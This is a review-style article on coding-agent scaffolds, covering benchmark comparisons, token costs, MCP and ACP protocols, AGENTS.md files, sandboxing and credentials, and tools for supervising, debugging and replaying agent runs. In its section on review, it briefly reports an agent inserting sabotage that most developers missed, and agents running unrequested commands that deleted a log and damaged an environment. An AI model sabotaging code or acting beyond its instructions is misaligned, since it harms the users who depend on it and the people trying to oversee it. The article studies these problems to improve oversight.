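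Liu and Han's study is the most informative because they also reran the agents with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as simply rerunning the agent. Changing the model altered 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That difference is very small given that Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens in every request, while mini-SWE-agent's take up 800.

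Some pairings of model and scaffold did differ, and no scaffold was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because of how it handles long replies. When a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat the shell-only agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the other 445.

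Dan and colleagues estimated that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares partly reflect how easy the benchmark has become. Two of the three models solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so a better scaffold could help them only slightly. The success rate of the weakest model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% with Pi to 91.6% with OpenCode.

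Earlier studies often found larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which scores for five scaffolds using the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the study partly measured how well each scaffold was connected. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points, more than many published gains from scaffolds.

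The same problem affects attempts to improve scaffolds automatically, in which a program repeatedly modifies a scaffold and keeps the versions that score best. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold that started with only a shell and evolved through trials with GPT-5.4. The evolved scaffold raised the score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.0% to 73.8%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested such methods on unseen tasks with three models, and their average score was 63.2% both before and after. These results give little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy from a better general-purpose scaffold.

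### Where the money goes

Scaffolds differ more in cost than in accuracy, but a simple scaffold isn't always cheap. Liu and Han trace the cost to three things: the fixed text sent with every request, what the scaffold keeps from earlier steps, and the number of steps. Fixed text of *p* tokens adds *np* to the earlier total of *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 for *n* steps of *k* tokens each. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps on an average hard task and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, Claude Code sends about 7.2 million tokens, including 1.7 million of fixed text. Mini-SWE-agent sends only 0.1 million tokens of fixed text but 10.1 million in total, because its history grows over more steps. The shell-only agent also used the most tokens of the three scaffolds in the real runs.

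GLM-5.3-Flash shows the opposite pattern. It took about the same number of steps in both scaffolds, but Claude Code's requests were longer, so a solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. The model was not detectably more accurate with Claude Code.

Vats and Golev compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. With one of the two models, Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. This is less than mini-SWE-agent's fixed text alone, even though Goose also loads a list of the project's files at the start, so Goose's counter probably leaves out text that the scaffold sends again at each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

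The first version of Arjmandi's study made a similar mistake. It treated all companies' input token counts alike, although only some companies' software includes reused text in the count. He corrected this, but the ratio for Claude Opus 4.8 is still uncertain because usage records are missing for 58 runs. Depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to, the neutral scaffold could have cost anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's.

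### Taking the tools away

Changing the whole scaffold changes its instructions, tools and memory at once. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept one scaffold and changed the tools. One version gave the agent bash and separate tools for reading, editing and searching files, while the other gave it only bash. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The amounts in brackets are the average cost of an attempt.

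| Model | SWE-bench, with file tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, with file tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

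The Nemotron results are what the developers of the shell-only agent would predict. The smallest model needs the file tools, and the middle one barely does. The largest does better without them on SWE-bench, at about half the cost. It makes 32% fewer calls there with bash alone, probably because it combines several operations in one command. A model that is good at bash can in effect write its own compact commands, so it needs SWE-agent's less.

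Mistral's model doesn't fit this pattern. With the file tools, it had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models, but it scored 23 points lower without them. Nearly a third of its bash-only runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the tools. It did somewhat better on Terminal-Bench with bash alone, but there were so few tasks that the difference could be chance. Skill with the shell is therefore partly separate from general coding ability, and a strong model can lack it.

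The strongest models seem able to work with or without interfaces of their own. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 in three other versions of Claude Code: one without the editing tools, one without the shell, and a release from a year earlier. Each time, it solved as many of the 45 tasks as usual, give or take one. A test this small could miss a moderate effect, but it rules out a collapse like Mistral's.

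A scaffold helps most clearly when the context window is small. Lewis gave an agent a window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes for each of 169 tasks. Redesigning the scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, and the new design helped three other models without retuning. With a wide window, the old and new scaffolds scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The reason may be that long conversations overflow a small window. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a window of 32,000 tokens when the conversation was not shortened. Shortening it raised the success rate by an average of 36 points, but by only 2.7 points with a window of 128,000 tokens. Dan and colleagues gave their models windows of a million tokens, so this advantage now matters mainly for small models that people run on their own machines, and for very long jobs.

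### Practice or design?

A model usually works best with tools it was trained on, so any of these comparisons may reflect its training as well as the quality of the interface. For example, 66% of Nemotron-3 30B's bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after the model called tools from its training that weren't available. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of whether bash is hard to use.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this with four open models that other groups had trained further for coding. One from Nebius, trained on runs in the OpenHands scaffold, scored 49.7% there, 46.0% in Claude Code, 35.8% in OpenCode and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another scored 52.6% in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls.

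Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra training, because the original models varied less between scaffolds. The variation was smaller in percentage points, but not always in proportion. The original Qwen3-32B lost nearly three quarters of its score, falling from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, while Nebius's model lost about three fifths. Some of the difficulty with a bare shell therefore existed before these models were trained on a particular scaffold.

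The leading commercial models seem to gain little from using their own developer's scaffold. Anthropic and OpenAI probably train their models partly in their own scaffolds, yet neither company's scaffold had a clear lead in Arjmandi's averages. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on Liu and Han's hard tasks, and it did about 2 points better there on their larger set, which could be chance. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that neither product beat METR's own simpler scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Arjmandi's results did vary by type of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on repairs to real codebases and 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems, though he noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

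Models' training data contains many examples of the shell and `grep` being used, but none of a newly designed interface. A model may therefore do better with bash even if the new interface would be better after equal practice with both. The success of shell-only agents is good evidence for giving today's models a shell, but much weaker evidence that bash's design suits agents.

Developers can make a model more flexible by training it on runs from more than one scaffold. *Orchard* (2026) describes a model trained on 107,000 recorded runs from two scaffolds. It solved between 45.0% and 64.3% of tasks across three scaffolds, whereas a model trained in only one produced invalid output in the others. Even with the broader training, the success rate dropped by up to 19 points between scaffolds.

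### When text is not enough

Nearly all these tests use problems that an agent can solve by reading code and running commands. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 tasks in which agents repair websites, games, mobile apps and server-monitoring systems. One task involves a game in which picking up a single item changes the on-screen counter from 0/2 to 2/2. In the code-only condition, an agent can edit files, run programs and read their text output. In the other, it can also take screenshots of the running program, click and type.

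OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra averaged 11.3% across the four kinds of software with code alone and 59.9% when it also had the graphical interface. On the server-monitoring tasks, its score rose from zero to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5, however, scored lower on websites with the graphical interface, falling from 8.3% to zero, and slightly lower on games.

The gains come mostly from tasks in which the agent has to get information from the application itself. One app contains a drawing of connected gears, and the repaired program has to make them turn accordingly. GPT-6-Astra worked out all 23 connections, while GPT-5.6-Sol misread two assemblies. When the instructions and source code specified everything, the average gain was close to zero. *CUA-SWE* therefore shows mainly that agents fail when they can't get the information they need. It doesn't show that they work better with pictures than with text, because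 the code-only agents had no text version of the same material. The benchmark also leaves out structured queries about the state of the application, which might have supplied some of the missing information.

Those missing queries are close to what Wang, Mei and colleagues want software to offer. An application that could list its gear connections on request would spare the agent from reading a drawing. But *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* contains no experiment, and none of the scaffold comparisons tests an application rebuilt in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' file tools, which had typed inputs and written descriptions of their errors and side effects, much as the proposal recommends. The largest Nemotron model did better without them. Language servers, which also return structured answers, had similarly mixed results. But in both cases the agent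 already had a familiar text command for the same job. The proposal is most promising for software that has only a graphical interface, and nobody has yet compared that interface with one built for agents.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also name several difficulties. If capabilities are too large, agents can't combine them freely, and if they are too small, planning becomes a burden. No mature standard exists for describing them. Easier access for agents also makes misuse easier. Many programs will have to serve both people and agents, so the graphical interface would remain, often for supervision and handling exceptions.

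The scaffold comparisons have even less bearing on Hassan and colleagues' proposal. Their argument for separate workbenches would hold even if agents solved every task with a bare shell, because people would still have to decide what to delegate and answer for the result. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well people supervise agents with each kind of workbench, which pass rates on repair tasks don't measure.

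## What tools and workspaces have been built for agents?

Part of what Wang, Mei and colleagues propose already exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer functions that agents can call. Anthropic launched it in November 2024. Without a standard, developers have to connect each agent to each service separately, so ten agents and a hundred services need up to a thousand connectors. With a standard, each agent and each service needs only one, or 110 in all. Anthropic says developers have built thousands of MCP servers. In July 2026, the MCP project reported almost half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, told the project that agents now make nearly 20% of its interactive queries.

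### One call under the Model Context Protocol

Suppose a company wants to let agents query the web server log from the repair job described earlier. It writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's scaffold contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The messages below follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, but omit some metadata that every request must carry.

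The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool:

```json
{
  "name": "count_requests",
  "description": "Count visits to one address in the log",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "address": {"type": "string"},
      "day": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["address"]
  }
}
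```

The `inputSchema` lists the arguments, their types, and which of them the caller must supply. Most clients copy every definition into the model's prompt. When the model produces a call to the tool, the client sends it to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "count_requests",
    "arguments": {"address": "/prices", "day": "2026-11-30"}
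  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, runs the function and returns the result, which the client adds to the prompt:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "412 visits"}],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the model gives an impossible date, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and a sentence explaining the problem. The specification recommends that clients pass these errors to the model so it can correct the call. By comparison, a Unix command's exit code indicates only that something failed.

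The Model Context Protocol has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server can't use the connection to work out which calls belong together. A server that keeps a browser open for an agent returns an identifier (a handle), which the model has to include in each later call. The project found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But an agent could lose track of its browser if the scaffold drops the handle while shortening the conversation.

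MCP helps most with software that otherwise has only a graphical interface. It does not ensure that the available functions are well designed. A tool definition resembles the contract that Wang, Mei and colleagues want, but it need not specify the format of the return value. According to the specification, clients should not trust a server's notes about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. MCP also leaves accountability to the people who use it. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

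### What tool definitions cost

The definition above is short, but many servers offer dozens of tools with long descriptions. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that these definitions use tokens on every request, even if the agent never calls the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives sizes for several common servers, and *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) collects others from public audits. Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* reproduces a count for every operation offered by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

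| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 | Anthropic |
| GitHub, all tools | 93 | 55,000 | 590 | *Tool Attention Is All You Need* |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 | Anthropic |
| Slack | 10–15 | 2,000 | 130–200 | *Tool Attention Is All You Need* |
| Cloudflare, all operations | 2,594 | 1,170,523 | 450 | Glama |

The two figures for Slack differ tenfold for about the same number of tools, so the length of the definitions probably depends a great deal on how the server's developers write them. Longer definitions can be more useful, though. When Anthropic added sample calls to its definitions, accuracy on tools with complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

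In Anthropic's example, five servers provide 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Resending them at each of a hundred steps, the scaffold would send 5.5 million tokens of definitions, slightly more than the five million for the growing conversation in the earlier example. Providers can reuse their computation for an unchanged prompt, so the specification now recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order. The definitions still take up room in the context window.

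One remedy is to load a definition only when the agent needs it. With Anthropic's tool search, the prompt initially contains a single search tool of about 500 tokens. The agent searches for a word such as "github", and the platform adds the few definitions that match. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the total from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, including the definitions found. In the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, external tools took up as much as 40% of the context before the first message, and the same change reduced this to less than 5%.

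A shorter list can also help the model pick the right tool. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Both models are now well behind the best ones. Searching takes an extra step, so there is little benefit with fewer than about ten tools.

### Calling tools from code

Tool results also take up room in the prompt. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent requests each person's expenses in turn, more than 2,000 items enter the prompt, and the model has to add them up. With the alternative method, the agent writes a short Python script that can call each tool as a function. The script runs in a sandbox, fetches and adds up the expenses, and returns only two or three names to the model.

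Cloudflare's *Code Mode* combines this method with search. Its server has two tools, `search` for finding operations and `execute` for running a script that uses them. Together they take about 1,000 tokens, however many operations the service has.

Token savings are typically smaller than in the most striking examples. Anthropic describes one case in which token use falls 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, but its average on a set of complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

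In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three openly available models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. The models called the tools either directly or from code. Rai published the analysis plan before the main runs. In a follow-up, Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns.

| Model | Direct calls | Code, no return descriptions | Code, with return descriptions | Tokens per task, direct calls | Tokens per task, code with descriptions |
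|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

When tools had good descriptions, calling them from code used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than calling them directly and clearly raised the success rate of two models. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with direct calls, probably because a model making direct calls sees each result before deciding what to do next. A script has to handle results the model hasn't seen, so the model needs to know in advance whether a tool returns, say, a list or a single record. MCP has a field for this, `outputSchema`, but a server's developers can leave it out.

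The agents in the code condition also searched for their tools, so the savings in the table come from both code and tool search. In a separate comparison, a small model chose the tools beforehand in both conditions. Code still raised Qwen's success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% and cut its token use by more than half. Rai generated the 119 tasks from only 21 templates, so the evidence is narrower than the number of tasks suggests.

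Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 commercial models to compare calling tools through code with calling them directly. Code matched or beat direct calls for 11 of them, including all five Claude models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the symbol for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made their longer scripts fail. Because the tools only returned the arguments they received, the test shows that most recent models can write the calls correctly, but not how well their scripts handle real data, which Rai's test covers better.

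An agent that calls tools from code doesn't have to read material that a person would skim. This works for much the same reason as the shell-only agents, which also combine several operations in one command. But someone has to run the model's code, and Anthropic warns that this requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring.

### Connecting agents to editors

MCP connects agents to tools, while the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects them to a person's code editor. The company behind the editor Zed developed ACP with Google, initially to bring Google's Gemini CLI agent into Zed. The company wanted to support many agents without integrating each one individually (Zed, 2025). JetBrains, which makes PyCharm, later joined the effort, and Zed's *The ACP Registry is Live* (2026) announced a shared registry through which developers can offer an agent to every compatible editor at once.

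The Agent Client Protocol, like MCP, consists of JSON requests and one-way notifications, according to its *Overview*. The editor usually starts the agent as a separate process on the same computer. They exchange version numbers and lists of optional features, and then the editor opens a session. When the user types a prompt, the editor sends it in a `session/prompt` request. The agent reports its progress through `session/update` notifications and can ask for permission before a tool call. When it finishes, it answers the `session/prompt` request with the reason it stopped.

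An agent can also ask the editor to read or write a file or run a command in a terminal. According to *The Agent Client Protocol Overview*, text read through the editor includes the user's unsaved edits. An agent that reads the file from disk gets the last saved version and might base its changes on outdated text.

File access is optional in ACP, however, and *ACP Protocol Support*, the documentation of one editor plugin, lists it as absent because agents use their own file tools. An agent using such a plugin could still miss unsaved edits. None of the methods in the overview gives the agent access to the editor's debugger or language server. ACP mainly benefits people, who can see what an agent is doing and approve its actions in a familiar window. It does little to make the underlying tools suit the agent better.

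### Instruction files in a repository

An agent starts each session without knowing which commands build a project or what its reviewers object to, so developers put this information in a text file called AGENTS.md in the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history. The scaffold adds the file to the prompt. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes several scaffolds that also support separate files for subfolders. Mistral Vibe, for example, loads a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder, which saves tokens.

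Three studies tested whether context files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured time and token use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also tested whether the code was correct.

| Study | Agents | Tasks | Change in tasks solved | Change in time or cost |
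|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 | Not measured | Median time −29%, median output tokens −17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by developers | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 138 | +2.4 points | Cost +19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by agents | The same | 300 and 138 | −0.5 and −2 points | Cost +20% and +23% |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 15 and 17 | About +2 and −2 points | Little overall |

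None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. Costs rose by an average of 19% across the four models, ranging from 6% to 42%.

The disagreement over cost is harder to explain. The first two studies both ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, although Khatri suggests that they used different agents. The studies' tasks and measures did differ. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files. They found a fall in the tokens the model wrote, but the median total, which includes everything the model read, rose by about 1%. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the full price of each run, and their agents ran more tests and read more files when they had instructions.

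The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program that installs Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But overviews of the codebase did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Khatri examined runs that narrowly failed and found design or coding mistakes, which better information about the project would not have prevented.

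A file seems most useful when it contains a fact that the agent would otherwise need time or effort to learn. In one of Khatri's repositories, AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code averaged 2.4 full test runs per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. That result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after seeing the data. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise developers to include only requirements that aren't already in the project's documentation. The files partly make up for an agent's lack of memory, but they contain only what someone has written down, and someone has to keep them up to date.

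OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, reads AGENTS.md and the older instruction files written for the Cursor editor, so developers who switch to it can keep their project's existing instructions. Because the platform is open, researchers can inspect its scaffold, record runs in it, and train models on those runs, as Nebius did. Models trained this way are not necessarily interchangeable between scaffolds, even if the scaffolds read the same instruction files.

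### A workspace for each agent

An agent may have to install a project's libraries in each new sandbox before it can run the tests. Developers can have an agent do this work in advance. The agent reads the project's files, installs the libraries the project needs, runs the tests, and uses the errors to work out what is missing. It then saves the steps as a script that can prepare later sandboxes.

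Gloaguen and colleagues used this method to build their benchmark. They asked Codex with GPT-5.2 to write a script that sets up the project, runs its tests and records the results. In 87% of cases, at least one test passed. That is a low bar, since a project can pass one test while many others fail because a library is missing. The projects were also relatively easy, because the researchers had chosen ones written in Python with an existing test suite and at least 400 proposed changes. The success rate could be much lower for a company codebase with several languages and private libraries.

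When several agents work on one project, each needs its own copy of the files. Git, the most common version-control system, can provide these copies as "worktrees", separate folders that share one history. Worktrees stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but agents can still interfere with each other if, for instance, they share a test database. Giving each agent its own container, which has separate files and processes, prevents more of these conflicts. Lulla and colleagues ran each repository in a new container and restored the original files after every task, so that nothing from one task affected the next.

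Agents that work in separate copies still have to combine their changes later. *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs whose changes might conflict. If 1% of pairs do, ten agents produce about one conflict every two times they combine their work, and a hundred agents produce about fifty each time. A person or another agent then has to resolve the conflicts, and the version-control server has to handle all the changes.

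Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need similar separation. A programmer is often logged in to many services, and an agent that runs under her account can use all of them, even if its task needs only one. The simplest solution is to remove what the task doesn't need. Khatri deleted all credentials from the test workspaces and blocked the command that uploads changes.

Some tasks do require access, but the agent's code doesn't need to hold the credential. In Cloudflare's design, a script receives a function for making requests, and the program outside the sandbox adds the credential to each one. InfoQ (2026) reports that the script also has no file system or environment variables, two common places to store credentials. Under MCP, a server can limit the tools it offers to those the user's permissions cover, and the specification advises checking those permissions again on every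 call. These limits narrow what an agent can reach, but an agent with permission to update customer records can still update the wrong record.

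## How can people follow, debug and undo an agent's work?

When an agent updates the wrong customer record, someone has to notice, find out why, and restore the record. Ordinary editors offer limited help because most of their features are for typing code. People who work with agents spend more of their time reviewing changes and reversing the bad ones.

### From typing to reviewing

In *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft watched 19 of the company's developers use the Cursor editor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers worked on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29 (55%).

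Developers who divided an issue into steps and checked each one succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who handed the agent the whole issue. The developers chose their own approach, so the issues may have differed too. One developer said they trusted the agent with a whole issue only if the issue was self-contained. If others did the same, the less successful approach was used on the easier issues.

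The developers watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts. When it changed code, they read the diff (a display of the lines added and removed) 67% of the time and the agent's explanation only 31% of the time. Cursor let them return the chat to an earlier checkpoint, but they did this in only 15% of issues and usually asked the agent to correct its mistake instead.

Developers could reject an edit, but not a terminal command that had already run. When a prompt hadn't asked for any commands, the agent still ran some 10% of the time. One command deleted a test log while a developer was reading it, and a long series of others damaged a second developer's environment so badly that the developer abandoned the issue.

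Most of the participants were new to Cursor, and the model is now far behind the best, so the success rates are dated. The reading problem has probably grown, because many developers now run several agents at once. Of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), eight typically ran three sessions at a time. The paper also cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. At 40 tokens a second, one minute of output takes seven and a half minutes to read.

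Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones are waiting for an answer. In a trial with 16 people, it increased the rate at which they completed short coding tasks by 63%, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. Faster completion also doesn't guarantee careful review. In another experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put in their code, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them.

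*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), based on sessions with 19 experienced developers, divides the supervision of an agent into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix the code by hand, and update reusable instructions.

### Stepping through a run

People who build agents also need to find out why a run failed. The model may have chosen badly, or the scaffold may have a bug. An ordinary debugger pauses the scaffold at lines of its source code. This shows how the scaffold contacts the model's provider, but little about why the agent edited the wrong file, for example. Developers therefore usually read the raw log, which can exceed a million tokens.

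*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that stops at the agent's actions instead. The developer adds a few calls to the scaffold, which create four stopping points in each turn of the loop:

1. Before a request to the model, the developer can read and rewrite the prompt.
2. After the model replies, the developer can change the reply to see how the scaffold handles it.
3. Before a tool call, the developer can change its arguments or substitute a different tool.
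4. After the tool finishes, the developer can edit its output before the model receives it.

At each point, the developer using AgentStepper can go on to the next event or let the agent run freely. The screen shows two conversations side by side, one between the scaffold and the model and one between the scaffold and its tools. Another language model summarizes each message in a sentence, and the developer can open the full text or compare it with an earlier prompt. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves the files as a Git commit on a separate branch, so the developer can see what each step changed even if the agent later reversed it or the run failed. Connecting AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code per agent.

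Hutter and Pradel tested the AgentStepper debugger with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used AgentStepper and half read the logs in Visual Studio Code. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, the median scores were almost the same, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with logs. The participants then looked for bugs in the scaffolds of two other agents. Those with AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with logs found it in 2 of 12. The 10 attempts exclude those of one AgentStepper user who already knew these agents. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with logs.

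In one of the bugs, a tool reported that it had applied an edit when it hadn't. The log contained the success message, so a reader had little reason to doubt it, but the missing edit was easy to spot in the recorded diffs.

The evidence that AgentStepper helps people find bugs is weak, although the researchers describe the difference as statistically significant. On each task, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six without it. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour would occur about 20% of the time if the tool made no difference. Pooling both tasks lowers this to about 5%, but counts every participant twice. All the participants examined finished runs, so the study tested AgentStepper's display but not its pausing or live editing.

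### Rerunning and replaying

A developer can often reproduce a bug in an ordinary program by running it again with the same input, but an agent may behave differently the second time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives several reasons: the model's output can vary, tools read files and services that have since changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

Output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model is supposed to always pick its most probable next token. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that this affects hosted models because the calculation depends on how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the agent may then take a different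 path. A model on the developer's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, produced identical output each time.

Small variations matter more in long runs. If each step has a 99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of repeating in full.

A replay avoids this by using a trace, a structured record of each model request, tool call and result from the original run. The scaffold runs again but receives the saved results, so it repeats the recorded steps without calling the model. Products use the word "replay" loosely. Three of the five replay modes in *NovaFabric* (2026), including the one called "exact", only inspect the trace.

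A full replay reproduces the failure, but the developer usually wants to know whether a change would have prevented it. Chawla and Koul therefore replay part of the run and execute the rest with new code. In one of their examples, an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. The partial replay takes the model's original reply from the recording, so the tool receives the same bad order, but it runs the tool live. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. If the tool's result also came from the recording, the test would show the same sale whatever the developer had changed.

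The method worked for all six incidents they tried. But they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves and used simulated models, so the results show that the method works but don't measure how often it would catch real faults. Live tools also have real effects, so the trading test needs a sandbox to keep the old version from placing the order again.

*Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with a real model. The researchers collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks. The same failure occurred 68% of the time when they reran a task from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they replayed the run up to the faulty step and continued live from there. Most faults came early, so the replay usually held only two or three steps constant. When it held at least nine constant, the gap between the methods grew from 13 percentage points to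 26.

A successful rerun is also weak evidence that a fix worked. Luan and colleagues reran 54 tasks that had originally succeeded, three times each with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Of the tasks that had originally failed, 6.9% got an accepted answer within three unchanged reruns. One of these tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the weather records, but in one rerun they gave the accepted answer of 30% while acknowledging that they had relied on general patterns. A developer who had changed the prompt before that rerun might have concluded that the change fixed the problem.

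### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved state that a person or agent can return to. Checkpoints differ mainly in how much they save. Suppose an agent repairing the log program edits the code, installs a library, starts a web server, adds rows to a shared database and emails a report. Reverting to the last Git commit restores the project's committed files, but it doesn't remove the library, stop the server, delete the new rows or recall the email.

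Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume*, compared the checkpoints in several agent systems. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the agent's position in its workflow, but not the files. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, saves the project's files after each edit or terminal command. It keeps the copies in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own, and includes files that the project's repository doesn't track. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, can save an entire sandbox, including the memory of its running programs. A file-system snapshot saves installed software as well as project files, but not running programs.

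| Checkpoint | Project files | Installed software | Running programs | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow (LangGraph) | No | No | No | No |
| Project files (Git, Cline) | Yes | No | No | No |
| File-system snapshot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
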